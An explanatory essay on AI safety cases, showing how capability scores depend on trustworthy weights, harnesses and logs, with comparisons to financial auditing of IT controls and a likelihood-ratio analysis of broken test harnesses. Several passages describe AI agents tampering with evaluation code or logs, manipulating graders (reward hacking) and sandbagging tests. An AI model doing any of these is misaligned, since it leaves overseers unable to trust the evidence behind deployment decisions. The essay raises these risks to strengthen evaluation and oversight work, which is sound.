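# How AI safety cases depend on the integrity of evaluation and logging infrastructure

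## What a safety case is and where its evidence comes from

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and carmakers, hospitals and builders of high-rises have since adopted it. Since 2024 it has drawn wide interest as a way to judge frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to safety cases in their safety policies. Most evidence in AI safety cases so far is behavioural, meaning it comes from what a model does in tests or in use. This evidence reaches the reader through computer systems that store, run and test the model and record the results. A fault or alteration in any of these systems can make a false claim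 look well supported.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objective in its illustrative sketch is to keep the yearly probability that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. The scope fixes the conditions under which the argument holds, such as who can use the model and which safeguards are running. The developer normally writes the case, someone else reviews it, and a board or regulator decides. Everyone presumes the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. Critics have long complained that safety cases give false assurance. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that the method works, though most practitioners consider it effective.

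### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments an AI developer can make into four categories: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, control measures would stop it, it is trustworthy despite its abilities, or credible AI advisers support the judgement that it is safe. Inability is the simplest argument and, according to *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), the one developers mostly relied on in 2024. The latter paper works out an inability argument for cyberattacks in detail.

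Their template uses a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence. A claim is a statement about the world, an argument is the reasoning that links one claim to more specific ones, and evidence directly supports the most specific claims. For example, a developer might claim that a model cannot help a technical non-expert find security holes in critical infrastructure. Nobody can test that directly, so the developer substitutes the narrower claim that the model scores below a set threshold on a suite of "capture the flag" exercises. In each exercise, the solver must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of text. If the suite has forty exercises, the threshold is ten, and the model solves three, the thirty-seven failures are the evidence. The substitution also needs a side-claim that the exercises and test conditions resemble the real task closely enough for failure on the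 exercises to indicate failure at the real task.

Older safety cases are based largely on the ways a system can fail. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes how AI safety cases have shifted towards arguments about model behaviour and emergent capabilities. These arguments depend heavily on testing. In the example, the evidence for a claim about an ability comes from forty attempts on one occasion.

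### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

A defeater is a reason to doubt a step in a safety case. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small drone whose safety case includes the claim that it can fly safely in current wind conditions. The defeater is the possibility of unexpected wind shear or turbulence higher up.

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds of defeater in the 1970s. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a conclusion is false, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports it. Pollock (2001), in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*, illustrates the second kind with an object that looks red. Someone who learns that a red lamp is shining on the object can no longer infer its colour from its appearance. But the lamp is no reason to think the object isn't red, since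 red things also look red under red light. Safety engineers also use both kinds of defeater, for example in *Assurance 2.0* (2020) and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021).

In the cyber example, a rebutting defeater would be evidence that an outside researcher got the same model to solve thirty of the forty exercises. An undercutting defeater would be the discovery that the tool the model used to type commands had crashed in most of the runs. The model might still be harmless, but the test would no longer be a reason to think so.

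Infrastructure faults are nearly always undercutting, and they are especially easy to miss in an inability argument. In ordinary software testing, a broken test rig tends to produce failures, which people then investigate. In an inability argument, failures are the hoped-for result, so they are less likely to prompt investigation. A crashed tool, a truncated answer or a weaker model loaded by mistake will each produce failed exercises, and each failed exercise appears to strengthen the case.

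### The path of one result

The figure "3 of 40" passes through seven steps before it reaches a decision-maker. Staff, intruders, faulty code or the model itself could change it at any step.

**Loading the weights.** A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds. An engineer or a script copies the files containing them from storage to the machines that will run the test. Staff can pick the wrong version, perhaps one saved before training had finished, and faulty code can load the right one incorrectly. An intruder can also replace the weights with poisoned ones, which *AI Integrity* (2026) lists among the main threats to a model's integrity. A model working as an agent, running commands and using tools over many steps, could do the same if it had access to the storage system.

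Serving software runs the weights and answers requests under particular settings, including a standing prompt, a limit on the length of answers and perhaps a filter that blocks dangerous requests. These settings, the weights and the available tools make up the configuration under test. Goemans and colleagues define inability as lacking a capability "even absent any safeguards", so a filter that staff forgot to switch off would invalidate the test, because the model would fail exercises that the filter blocked. Faulty serving code could also cause failures by cutting answers short. Anyone who controls the servers, including an intruder or an agent, could change the settings for the length of the test and then change them back.

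The evaluation harness is the software that gives a model its tasks and tools, runs it, scores the result and records what happened. One widely used harness is Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. Harnesses can have bugs that affect the evidence. For example, release notes from UK AISI list a fix to stop an agent's commands from bypassing transcript recording and output checks. Staff or an intruder could also edit the task files, and an agent that can run and edit code could tamper with the harness, which is itself code.

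In a capture-the-flag exercise, the scorer only compares two strings. Open-ended tasks often need a second language model as grader, which can make kinds of errors that a string comparison cannot. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore tells evaluators to check automated scores against human judgement on a representative sample. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. The model being evaluated can also interfere with scoring. In *RewardHackingAgents* (2026), a benchmark for agents that do machine-learning engineering, agents frequently manipulated the evaluator when its code was in a workspace they could edit. Reward hacking normally means raising a score, whereas an inability argument is vulnerable to a model that lowers its score. The same write access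 would allow either.

Inspect writes a log for each task it evaluates. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, the log holds the model's name, the settings, any errors, the overall results, and every sample with its input, output and score. By default, it keeps the raw requests and responses for only the first few calls to each model, plus any calls that failed. Staff sometimes have good reason to change a log afterwards, for instance when a grader had a bug. Inspect's score-editing function preserves the original score and records the editor's name and reason. But the same documentation also shows how to read a log into memory, edit it and write it back. Staff can use this method without leaving a record of the change, and so can an intruder or an agent with permission to write to the folder.

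**Summarising.** An analyst or a script reads the logs and computes the figure. Code can drop data unnoticed at this stage. Another Inspect fix corrected a log-reading function that missed samples added while an evaluation was running. The analyst can also leave out an awkward run or count a crashed run as a failed exercise. Goemans and colleagues point out that evaluators may face commercial pressure to choose tasks on which the system does badly, and the same pressure would apply to choosing which runs to report. The International Network's guidance asks evaluators who adjust a test between runs to document each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

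Someone quotes the result, "3 of 40", in the safety case next to the name of a model. By then weeks may have passed, and engineers may have updated the model that customers or staff are using, in which case the number describes the version that was tested and not the one in use.

### Four assumptions behind the number

A reader who accepts "3 of 40" as evidence also accepts four statements that the number itself does not display:

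1. The weights were under control. The files on the test machines were the ones the developer meant to test, and nobody had tampered with them.
2. The tested configuration is the one in use. The weights, prompts, tools, filters, sampling settings and serving software in the test match those in the deployment that the safety case covers, or the case explains why the differences do not matter.
3. The harness measured what it reports. A recorded failure means that the model had a fair attempt at the exercise and did not solve it.
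4. The log is complete and unaltered. It contains every run that took place, as it took place.

If any one of these is false, the score no longer supports the claim. For example, an accurate log doesn't help if it records the wrong model. Even if all four are true, the inference can still fail. The exercises may be poor stand-ins for real attacks, the evaluators may not have drawn out the model's full ability, or the model may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The template by Goemans and colleagues has separate branches for proxy tasks and for weak elicitation, which includes sandbagging. For errors in carrying out the evaluation, it lists a single item of evidence, which is independent reviews or secondary analyses of the results.

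### Hashes and digital signatures

Two standard tools from cryptography help to show that a file is the one it should be.

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file or record that changes if any part of the content changes. The common SHA-256 method turns an input of any size into a string of 64 characters. The string for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the string for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. A developer can compute the hash of the weights when a safety case is approved and later compare it with the hash of the files on the servers. *AI Integrity* recommends doing this periodically for models in service, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel. It also notes that the method fits training much less well, because the weights keep changing and leave no stable reference for comparison.

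Someone who can replace a file can often replace the hash stored beside it, so a hash alone may not reveal the change. A digital signature addresses this with a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and a matching public key, which the signer publishes. Software combines the private key with the record's hash to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the record. Suppose an evaluator signs a log that shows nine solved exercises, and a colleague later changes the nine to a three. The colleague can compute a new hash for the altered log but cannot produce a matching signature without the evaluator's private key, so the check fails when a reviewer runs it.

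Hashes and signatures protect content only from the moment someone applies them. If the harness miscounted, the signature on its log will still be valid even though the number is wrong. If the colleague made the change before the evaluator signed, the check will also pass. These tools can therefore help with the assumptions about weights, configuration and logs, provided that people compute them early and guard the keys, but they do very little to support the assumption that the harness measured what it reports.

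### Evidence about the product and evidence about the process

Test scores are evidence about the product, which here is the model. Process evidence covers how people made the model and the scores, including who could change the weights, who reviewed the last edit to the harness, and whether an evaluator could rewrite a log alone. Feakins and colleagues write that aircraft are safe to deploy because of engineering decisions taken throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". Aerospace engineers do run tests, such as measuring the effect of a bird strike on a propeller, but each test is one step in a longer argument. They argue that many AI safety cases, by contrast, say only that the developer looked for problems at deployment and found none. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) also objects to basing deployment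 decisions on product evidence alone.

Safety cases spread partly because the older approach, in which manufacturers complied with fixed design rules, did not push companies to think about whether their systems were safe. For this reason, Buhl and colleagues insist that a safety case must be about outcomes and that a list of good practices is not enough. A developer with excellent procedures can still build a dangerous model.

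In the cyber example, however, process evidence has a narrower use, to which the objection does not apply. It supports the four assumptions, which the score itself cannot do, because a faulty harness may well produce the same "3 of 40" if run again. Goemans and colleagues already accept some process evidence, including independent review of the elicitation report and of transcripts from individual runs, and audits of a developer's internal quality management. *AI Integrity* adds records of who approved a deployment and what testing took place. Common standards for such evidence are still underdeveloped. When the US standards agency NIST sought comments on its draft guidance for benchmark tests in early 2026, it wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations were "only beginning to emerge".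 Financial auditors have a more settled practice, because they routinely have to decide whether to trust a figure from a client's computer. They start with general IT controls, which are the controls over access, changes and operations that affect everything the computer produces.

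## How auditors decide whether to rely on a computer system

An auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts are correct in all important respects. Most of the figures come from the company's own software, and a large company records too many transactions for anyone to check by hand. Auditors therefore base their trust in a report on the program that produced it, and their trust in the program on the controls over it. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the rules for audits of listed companies. Many other countries follow or adapt the International Standards on Auditing, including ISA 315, which covers the risks that computer systems bring. Australia's Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (AUASB) issues the Australian version, ASA 315.

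### From the opinion down to the controls

A company that sells on credit expects some customers never to pay, so it deducts an allowance for bad debts from the total they owe. An auditor who wants to rely on the allowance follows it down through the company's systems:

1. The opinion rests on a report. The company works out the allowance from a system-generated list of unpaid invoices, sorted by how long overdue they are. Accountants call this an ageing report.
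2. The report rests on an automated calculation. A program compares each invoice's due date with the date of the report and puts the invoice in an age band.
3. The calculation rests on the general IT controls around the program.

An appendix to AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 315 Identifying and Assessing the Risks of Material Misstatement* (2021) sorts general IT controls into access, change and operations. Access controls make sure that people log in as themselves, have only the permissions their jobs need, and lose those permissions when they leave. Under change controls, someone tests and approves a new version of a program before it goes into use, and the people who write changes cannot also install them. Operations controls cover scheduled jobs, backups and the detection of intruders. Companies may need these controls in the application, the database beneath it, the operating system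 and the network, because a weakness in one place can let someone bypass the controls in another. For example, someone who can edit the database directly could change an invoice's due date without opening the ageing program.

*ASA 315 and the Auditor's Responsibilities for General IT Controls* (2022), by AUASB staff, explains that general IT controls are too imprecise to catch a wrong figure on their own. Information processing controls, which act on the data itself, are meant to catch such errors. For example, accounting software may refuse to post a purchase unless the order, the shipping document and the supplier's invoice all agree. This "three-way match" can catch a clerk's typing error, which a password control would miss because the clerk is entitled to log in. But the match works only if nobody tampers with it, and general IT controls are there to prevent tampering.

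The same staff guidance describes an auditor who tests a three-way match, finds that it works, and confirms that privileged users cannot make unauthorised changes to it. But nothing prevents unauthorised access to the database holding the usernames and passwords of the people who are allowed to change the match. An intruder could use one of those passwords to alter the match while appearing to be an authorised user. AUASB staff conclude that the auditor may be unable to rely on the test results, even though both tested controls worked.

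Good general controls also save auditors work. Under PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard for auditing a company's internal controls, an auditor may "benchmark" a fully automated control because it is not prone to human slips. The auditor tests the control once, then can skip that test in later years after verifying that the control has not changed. This is allowed only if the general controls over access, changes and operations are effective and the auditor keeps testing them. The program's data also matters, since an interest calculation can go wrong if someone alters the table of rates, even when the code has not changed.

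### What an auditor must show about a company's own reports

Before using information that the company produced, an auditor has to evaluate whether it is good enough for the purpose. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the US standard on audit evidence, lets the auditor either test the information's accuracy and completeness directly or test the controls over them, including general IT controls where they apply. An ageing report, for example, is complete if it lists every unpaid invoice, and accurate if each entry has the right customer, amount and age. The information must also be precise and detailed enough for the audit.

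*IT Audit Considerations for Information Produced by the Entity (IPE)*, guidance from the accounting firm BDO, describes how to test a report of invoices for completeness and accuracy. To test completeness, the auditor picks invoices from the underlying records and looks for them on the report. To test accuracy, the auditor picks entries from the report and traces them back to the records. The auditor can also recompute the invoices' ages and the totals. Both tests are needed because a sample drawn from the report can't include an invoice that is missing from it.

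The PCAOB states that auditors cannot make up for poor-quality evidence by collecting more of the same type. For example, running a faulty ageing program ten times only repeats the same error. The PCAOB also requires auditors to test a control directly rather than infer that it works from correct figures, since figures can be correct by luck or because nobody happened to make a mistake that year.

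An auditor needs to take similar care with electronic information that the company received from outsiders and then gave to the auditor, such as a customer's purchase order. For financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, PCAOB (2025) requires the auditor to learn how the company received, stored and processed this information. The auditor must then test whether the company modified it, or test the controls over that handling.

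### A worked example: the overdue invoices

Suppose customers owe a wholesaler $10 million on 400 unpaid invoices on 31 December. The ageing program sorts the invoices into four bands by age, and the wholesaler multiplies each band's total by the share it expects to lose.

| Age of invoice | Amount owed | Expected loss | Allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet due | $6,000,000 | 1% | $60,000 |
| 1–30 days overdue | $2,000,000 | 5% | $100,000 |
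| 31–90 days overdue | $1,200,000 | 20% | $240,000 |
| Over 90 days overdue | $800,000 | 50% | $400,000 |
| Total | $10,000,000 | | $800,000 |

The auditor has decided that an error of $250,000 would be material, meaning large enough to matter to someone relying on the accounts. In October, the auditor tested the controls over the program and found no problems. In January, the auditor learns that a developer had administrator access to the program all year and that the system kept no log of what the developer did.

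The accounting firm KPMG warns in *IT controls and ICFR* (2024), on internal control over financial reporting, that administrator access can bypass other controls and so weaken many of them at once. It also reports that material weaknesses in change management often arise because developers can both write changes and put them into use.

A small edit could cause a material error. Suppose the developer made the program restart its count of days whenever staff sent a reminder. If this moved $600,000 of old invoices from the over-90-day band to the 1–30-day band, the company would apply a 5% loss rate to them when it should apply 50%. The accounts would then understate the correct allowance of $1,070,000 by $270,000. Comparing the report's total with the ledger would not reveal the error, because the total owed would still be $10 million.

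The auditor can no longer rely on the program's sorting of invoices. The October test results and the benchmark from earlier years do not help, because both are useful only if unapproved changes could not reach the program. The auditor also cannot rely on the credit manager's monthly review of the ageing report, since the manager was reading the program's output. CAQ (2019), guidance from the US Center for Audit Quality, states that a control that uses a system-generated report depends partly on the controls over that report. Other reports from the same program are in doubt too, including any list from which the auditor drew a sample.

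The discovery doesn't affect evidence that never passed through the program. Customers may have written directly to the auditor to confirm what they owe, and bank statements may show that some of them paid in January. The auditor can also still rely on the $10 million total if it comes from a separate ledger that the developer could not access. The $800,000 allowance may still be right, because the discovery is an undercutting defeater, which removes support for the figure without showing that it is wrong.

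### Restoring reliance

The auditor can look for a compensating control, a separate control that limits the harm when another has failed. The PCAOB accepts one only if it is precise enough to prevent or detect a material error. If the credit manager investigates only when the allowance moves by more than $400,000, the $270,000 error would go unnoticed. But suppose a clerk recalculates the age of every invoice above $5,000 each month from signed contracts and delivery notes, and these invoices total $9.6 million. Even if the program had moved all of the remaining $400,000 from the oldest band to the newest, the error would be at most 49% of that, or $196,000. The clerk's check is therefore precise enough, and the auditor can rely on it after confirming that the clerk did it.

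Another option is to look for evidence that nobody changed the program. When a control against unauthorised changes has failed, AUASB staff suggest checking the application's change log for any such changes. That won't work here because the log does not cover the developer. The auditor could compare the program with an approved copy stored where the developer had no access. A match would show that the program was unaltered on the day of the comparison, but the developer could have changed it in December and restored it in January.

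The most dependable remedy in this case is to test the report directly. The auditor exports the 400 invoices, recalculates each one's age in separate software, checks the total against the ledger and compares a sample of due dates with the contracts. The auditor then doesn't have to rely on the program, but the recalculation still uses the due dates stored in the database. If the developer could also edit those dates, the recalculation would reproduce any false ones, and the auditor would need dates from outside the company, such as those on the customers' own copies of the invoices.

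If the recalculated allowance is $800,000, the auditor can accept the year-end figure. But the recalculation doesn't make the program more trustworthy, so a report it produced in June remains unsupported. An auditor can therefore approve a company's accounts and still reject its controls.

### A good rule and a rule that people follow

An auditor tests a control's design and its operation separately. A control is well designed if it would prevent or detect important errors when competent people carry it out as intended. It operates effectively if people do carry it out that way. At the wholesaler, a policy that two people must approve every change to the ageing program has a design flaw if the developer can install changes without approval. If the system normally blocks developers, but an administrator let one in for an urgent repair in May and forgot to withdraw the access, the control was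 well designed but did not operate effectively.

Asking staff about a control is the weakest way to test it, because they can describe a control they don't perform. The PCAOB ranks the usual methods from least to most persuasive as asking, watching, inspecting documents and performing the control again, and it does not accept asking alone as sufficient. A control can still count as effective after an occasional lapse, but the auditor has to judge how each lapse affects the risk.

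Auditors also consider how long controls have worked. US auditors of larger listed companies give an opinion on internal controls as well as one on the accounts, and the two need evidence from different periods. The opinion on controls applies to a single date, usually the last day of the financial year. It requires evidence that the controls worked for long enough before that date, which can be less than the full year. But to use the controls as support for the accounts, an auditor needs evidence that they worked throughout the period for which the auditor relies on them.

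Suppose the wholesaler had discovered the problem itself and removed the developer's access on 1 September. By 31 December, the new arrangement might have run for long enough to support a favourable opinion on controls, but it would not be evidence that the reports from January to August were reliable. An edit made in June would also still be in the program in December, so the auditor would need to test the calculation again. Similarly, if a lab tightens access to its evaluation harness in September, that does not make the scores it recorded in March more reliable.

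Auditors often test controls before the year ends and update their conclusions later, a step they call rolling forward. How much more evidence they need depends on the risk, the strength of the earlier tests, the time remaining and whether the controls may have changed. If the risk is low, asking staff about changes may be enough for this step. At the wholesaler, the October tests left almost three months to cover.

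### How serious a failure is

The PCAOB defines a deficiency as a flaw in the design or operation of a control that leaves staff unable to prevent or detect errors promptly during their normal work. A material weakness is a deficiency, or several together, that creates a reasonable possibility that a material error in the accounts will go uncaught. A significant deficiency is less severe than a material weakness but still deserves the attention of the people overseeing the company's financial reporting. A single material weakness requires the auditor to give an adverse opinion on internal controls, unless restrictions on the auditor's work prevent any opinion.

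Severity depends on what could go wrong, whether or not anything did. At the wholesaler, the possible $270,000 error exceeds the $250,000 threshold, so without the clerk's monthly check, the access problem would probably be a material weakness even if the developer never changed the program. Minor failures can also be serious in combination. Sharing passwords and being late in removing former employees' access might each be tolerable, but together they could let a former employee make a change that nobody can trace.

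The software company Qualtrics received an adverse opinion of this kind for its 2022 financial year (Appel, 2023). The company disclosed a material weakness in how management assessed risks around its general IT controls, including certain controls over access and change management. The weakness also extended to the information staff used to carry out other controls.

### When another company runs the system

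Many companies pay someone else to run their payroll, accounting software or servers. Each customer's auditor may need evidence about the provider's controls, so the provider hires its own auditor and shares the report. PCAOB's *AS 2601* describes two kinds of report. One covers only whether the controls were suitably designed and in place on a given date. It helps a customer's auditor understand the system and plan the audit, but gives no grounds for relying on the controls. The other adds tests of whether selected controls worked over a stated period, and can support reliance.

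Even the fuller report leaves a good deal out:

- It does not evaluate the controls at each customer. A provider may design its system on the assumption that customers will, say, remove their own former employees, and a customer that neglects this may not get the protection the report describes.
- It gives no opinion on the operation of controls that the provider's auditor did not test. The provider may also have chosen the control objectives itself.
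- It covers a past period. If the report ends in September and the customer's year ends in December, the customer's auditor has to find out what changed in between and may need more evidence.
- It offers reasonable assurance, which is short of certainty, and errors or fraud may still have escaped detection.

The provider may itself use other providers, which the PCAOB covers in a separate interpretation, *AI 18* (here "AI" stands for auditing interpretation). The customer's auditor remains responsible for judging whether the evidence is enough, and cannot cite the provider's auditor as a partial basis for its opinion.

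An AI developer that runs its evaluations on rented servers would face the same limits. A report on the cloud company might show that guards control entry to the data centre and that the company tests its own software updates. This would be little help in judging whether an engineer at the developer can overwrite the evaluation logs stored on those servers.

### How often IT controls fail

After the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required US listed companies to assess their own financial controls, and larger ones to have an auditor assess them too. Some companies' controls fail even though they know an auditor will assess them. Audit Analytics' *SOX 404 Disclosures* (2023) counted 257 adverse auditor opinions on internal controls for the 2022 financial year, or 7.6% of the total. Auditors cited information technology, software or security problems in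 54.5% of the 257, up from 35.0% in 2018 and 42.7% in 2021. This was the most common type of problem for the first time in five years.

KPMG's *Trends in material weaknesses* (2026) examined 3,307 annual reports and found that 238 companies had disclosed material weaknesses in the 2025 financial year. Of these companies, 58% cited IT, software, security or access problems, up from 31% in 2021. KPMG attributes the rise partly to audits covering more computer systems. The great majority of the system problems involved user access, such as excessive permissions, slow removal of people who had left and inadequate access reviews. KPMG counted companies' disclosures, whereas Audit Analytics counted auditors' adverse opinions, so the two sets of figures do not form a single series.

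One of the filings that KPMG quotes shows how some controls depend on others. A company found a material weakness in automated controls, and in the general IT controls behind them, for tools that brought in data from outside processors. It then concluded that the automated and manual controls that used information from the affected systems were also ineffective.

One adverse opinion can cite several problems, and a weakness requires only a reasonable possibility of material error, so these figures do not mean that the accounts were wrong in over half of these cases. The share citing IT also depends on which reports are counted. When Audit Analytics included management's own assessments, which many smaller companies file without an auditor's opinion, only 22.4% of adverse reports for 2022 cited IT, and shortages of trained accounting staff were far more common. Still, IT controls are a leading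 problem at companies whose controls auditors examine every year. AI developers probably have at least as many such problems, because their evaluation systems are newer and change quickly.

### Where the comparison with AI is weak

An auditor who distrusts a company's software can check parts of the ledger against sources outside the company. The bank keeps its own record of the cash, customers know what they owe, and the company eventually either receives payment for each unpaid invoice or doesn't. The PCAOB generally treats evidence from a knowledgeable independent source as more reliable than evidence from within the company.

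A capability score cannot be checked against an external total in this way, because no bank or customer holds a second record of how many of the forty cyber exercises the model could have solved. An independent team could repeat the test with its own harness, and a result close to three would be reassuring. But if the team recorded nine, the discrepancy alone would not show which score was wrong, because the team might have used better tools or prompts. An evaluator can reconcile some parts of the record, such as the number of runs in a log against the computing time used, but not the ability that the score is meant to measure. Direct testing could establish the wholesaler's figure when its controls failed. It is less conclusive for a capability score, so an AI evaluator has to rely more on the controls over the harness and its records.

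Accounting software also does not change its behavior to pass an audit. Auditors do expect deception from people. The PCAOB warns that staff can defeat controls by colluding and that managers can override them. It tells auditors to vary their tests from year to year so that companies cannot predict them, and notes that people may perform a task differently when an auditor is watching. But benchmarking works because auditors assume that the program itself does not react to being tested, so last year's test still counts if the code and its data are the same. A model that sandbags breaks this assumption. An evaluator could prove that the weights and settings in use are identical to those tested and still not know whether the model would behave the same way outside the test.

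The model may also have access to the systems that produce the evidence about it. The wholesaler's developer and ageing program were separate, so the auditor could ask what the developer had done to the program. An AI agent that can edit files on the machines running its own evaluation is both the software being assessed and a user that can change the evidence. Separating employees' duties does not address this unless someone also treats the agent as a user and limits its permissions.

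In *Are IT General Controls Outdated?*, Albeda (2022) compared the standard ISA 315 list of general IT controls with broader security frameworks and found that the list omitted, among other things, monitoring systems for anomalies and protecting the integrity of logs. Albeda, an IT auditor, also calls it debatable whether confidentiality matters as much as integrity in a financial audit. Confidentiality does matter for model weights, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

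Finally, auditors measure errors in money and can compare them with a threshold. A single capability test allows a similar comparison. If the score is three and the threshold is ten, seven successes wrongly recorded as failures would be enough to change the result, so a fault that could have affected only two exercises matters much less than one that could have affected twenty. But a safety case combines many kinds of evidence with no common unit, and it makes a claim about future use, whereas accounts describe a past period. Its author therefore has to work out how much of the argument depended on the evidence each fault affected.

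## How doubt about infrastructure weakens a safety argument

Suppose the developer in the cyber example reports its "3 of 40" result, and a month later an engineer discovers that the harness sometimes lost its connection to the practice systems and recorded those runs as failures. Nobody can tell which runs this affected. The fault is an undercutting defeater, so it is not evidence that the model is dangerous. But the developer still loses its justification for deployment, because the system counts as unsafe until the developer shows that it is safe.

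Some safety engineers use eliminative argumentation, a method that builds confidence in a claim by removing doubts about it. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) explains that this method reserves "undercutting" for flaws in an inference and calls reasons to distrust the evidence itself "undermining" defeaters. A corrupted log is therefore an undermining defeater, while an accurate score from the wrong version of the model is an undercutting one. Pollock's broader sense of "undercutting" covers both, and either one removes the claim's support.

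People often know only that a fault in the infrastructure is possible. *Certus* (2025), which presents a language for assessing confidence in safety cases, treats belief in a defeater (a reason to doubt the argument) as a matter of degree. Most doubts about infrastructure are hard to believe but impossible to rule out, and even a small one can remove much of a safety case's support.

### Where claims about infrastructure belong

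In *A Structured Approach to Selecting and Justifying Software Safety Evidence*, Hawkins and Kelly separate primary evidence, which supports a safety claim directly, from backing evidence, which gives people reason to accept that support. In the cyber example, the "3 of 40" result is primary evidence. A record of who could edit the task files and an independent review of the harness are backing evidence.

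They recommend a small separate argument for each item of evidence. Whoever writes the argument lists what went into producing the item, including the people, tools, written procedure and test cases, and asks how each could have gone wrong. For example, the developers may have tested their own work, staff may not have followed the procedure, or a poor testing tool may have passed software that does not do what it should. The writer then addresses each possible failure with a claim that needs its own support, such as "the testing tools have sufficient integrity".

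If several results come from one harness, the safety case should state the claim about the harness once and link every result to it. Suppose nine of a case's twelve test results on cyberattacks, biology and sabotage came from the same harness. A reader may take the twelve results for twelve separate reasons to believe the model is safe. The links show which nine results a fault in the harness would affect. Gohar and colleagues suggest recording the assumptions behind each defeater, including those about the reliability of evidence, and keeping the reasoning even when someone dismisses the defeater. Reviewers can then reopen the matter if circumstances change.

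*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) presents a draft safety case for a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent. One branch of the case relies on two claims about what the model cannot do. The paper lists the claims' reliance on the same evaluation method as a high-severity defeater, because one flaw in the method could undermine both.

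### How much support a small doubt removes

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one hypothesis over another:

likelihood ratio = probability of the result if the model is safe ÷ probability of the result if it is dangerous

The odds of safety after the test are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. The numbers below are the author's own illustration, not results from a real evaluation. A "pass" is a result that counts towards safety, such as fewer than ten solved exercises.

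Suppose a safe model passes an evaluation with probability 0.95 and a dangerous one with probability 0.02. A safe model is then 47.5 times as likely to pass as a dangerous one (0.95 ÷ 0.02). After a pass, someone who started with even odds would put the chance that the model is dangerous at about 2%.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the harness is broken and always reports a pass. If *b* is the chance of a broken harness, the ratio becomes:

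[*b* + (1 − *b*) × 0.95] ÷ [*b* + (1 − *b*) × 0.02]

With *b* at 0.1, the ratio is 0.955 ÷ 0.118, or about 8, and the same person would now put the chance of danger at 11%. The ratio falls because the denominator is almost six times larger, since a dangerous model that passes has now most likely done so on a broken harness. The numerator hardly changes, because a safe model would nearly always have passed anyway.

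More tests on the same harness barely help. For *n* passes in a row, 0.95 and 0.02 in the formula become 0.95ⁿ and 0.02ⁿ, assuming a working harness gives independent results.

| Chance of a broken harness | One pass | Two passes | Three passes | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 47.5 | 2,256 | about 107,000 | none |
| 1% | 32 | 87 | 86 | 100 |
| 10% | 8.1 | 9.1 | 8.7 | 10 |

The ceiling exists because a dangerous model on a broken harness passes every time. The probability that a dangerous model produces a run of passes therefore cannot fall below *b*, the chance that the harness is broken, however long the run. Since a safe model produces the same run with probability at most 1, the ratio cannot exceed 1 ÷ *b*. Cutting *b* from 10% to 1% raises the ratio for a single pass to about 32, well above the previous ceiling of 10. An evaluator with a spare week would gain more from checking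 this harness than from running the test again.

The third pass slightly weakens the evidence. A safe model fails 5% of the time on a working harness, so a long run of passes starts to suggest that the harness is broken. After ten passes, the ratio in the bottom row has fallen to 6.4.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) analysed this effect in police line-ups in *Too good to be true*. In their model, a badly run line-up leads witnesses to pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If 1% of line-ups are like this and the suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%. If only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are still weaker evidence than three. They also applied the analysis to the computer tests for prime numbers that cryptography depends on, and concluded that some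 earlier analyses had underestimated the rate of false negatives by a factor of up to 2⁸⁰.

Nobody knows the true chance that a given harness is broken, so the formula is more useful for comparing options than for producing a final probability. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applied a quantitative method to a case about cyber misuse, similarly suggests that comparative judgements should help with deployment decisions even if the method can't establish an absolute level of confidence. Gohar and colleagues also warn that people can manipulate numerical confidence scores to make a case look rigorous.

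### What independent evidence would change

If the developer repeats the test on a second harness that also has a 10% chance of being broken, and the two fail independently, the ratios multiply. Two passes then favour safety by about 65 to 1, compared with 9 to 1 for two passes on one harness.

Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments*, worked out when a second instrument is better than a second reading from the first. In their model, an instrument is either perfectly reliable or gives positive results at random. The advantage of repeating a reading is that consistent results suggest the instrument is not random. This outweighs the benefit of independence only if the instrument is more likely than not to be unreliable and an unreliable one would seldom give a positive result. A harness that always reports a pass when broken does not meet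 the second condition, so using a second harness is better than rerunning the first.

Testing for something different on the same harness may not help either. Bovens and Hartmann show that if one instrument confirms two different predictions of a hypothesis, the second confirmation can make the hypothesis less likely. This happens mostly when people have little trust in the instrument, a faulty one would usually give positive results, and the predictions are weak tests of the hypothesis. A developer therefore cannot assume that adding biology and sabotage tests to the cyber tests makes up for doubts about the harness that runs all three.

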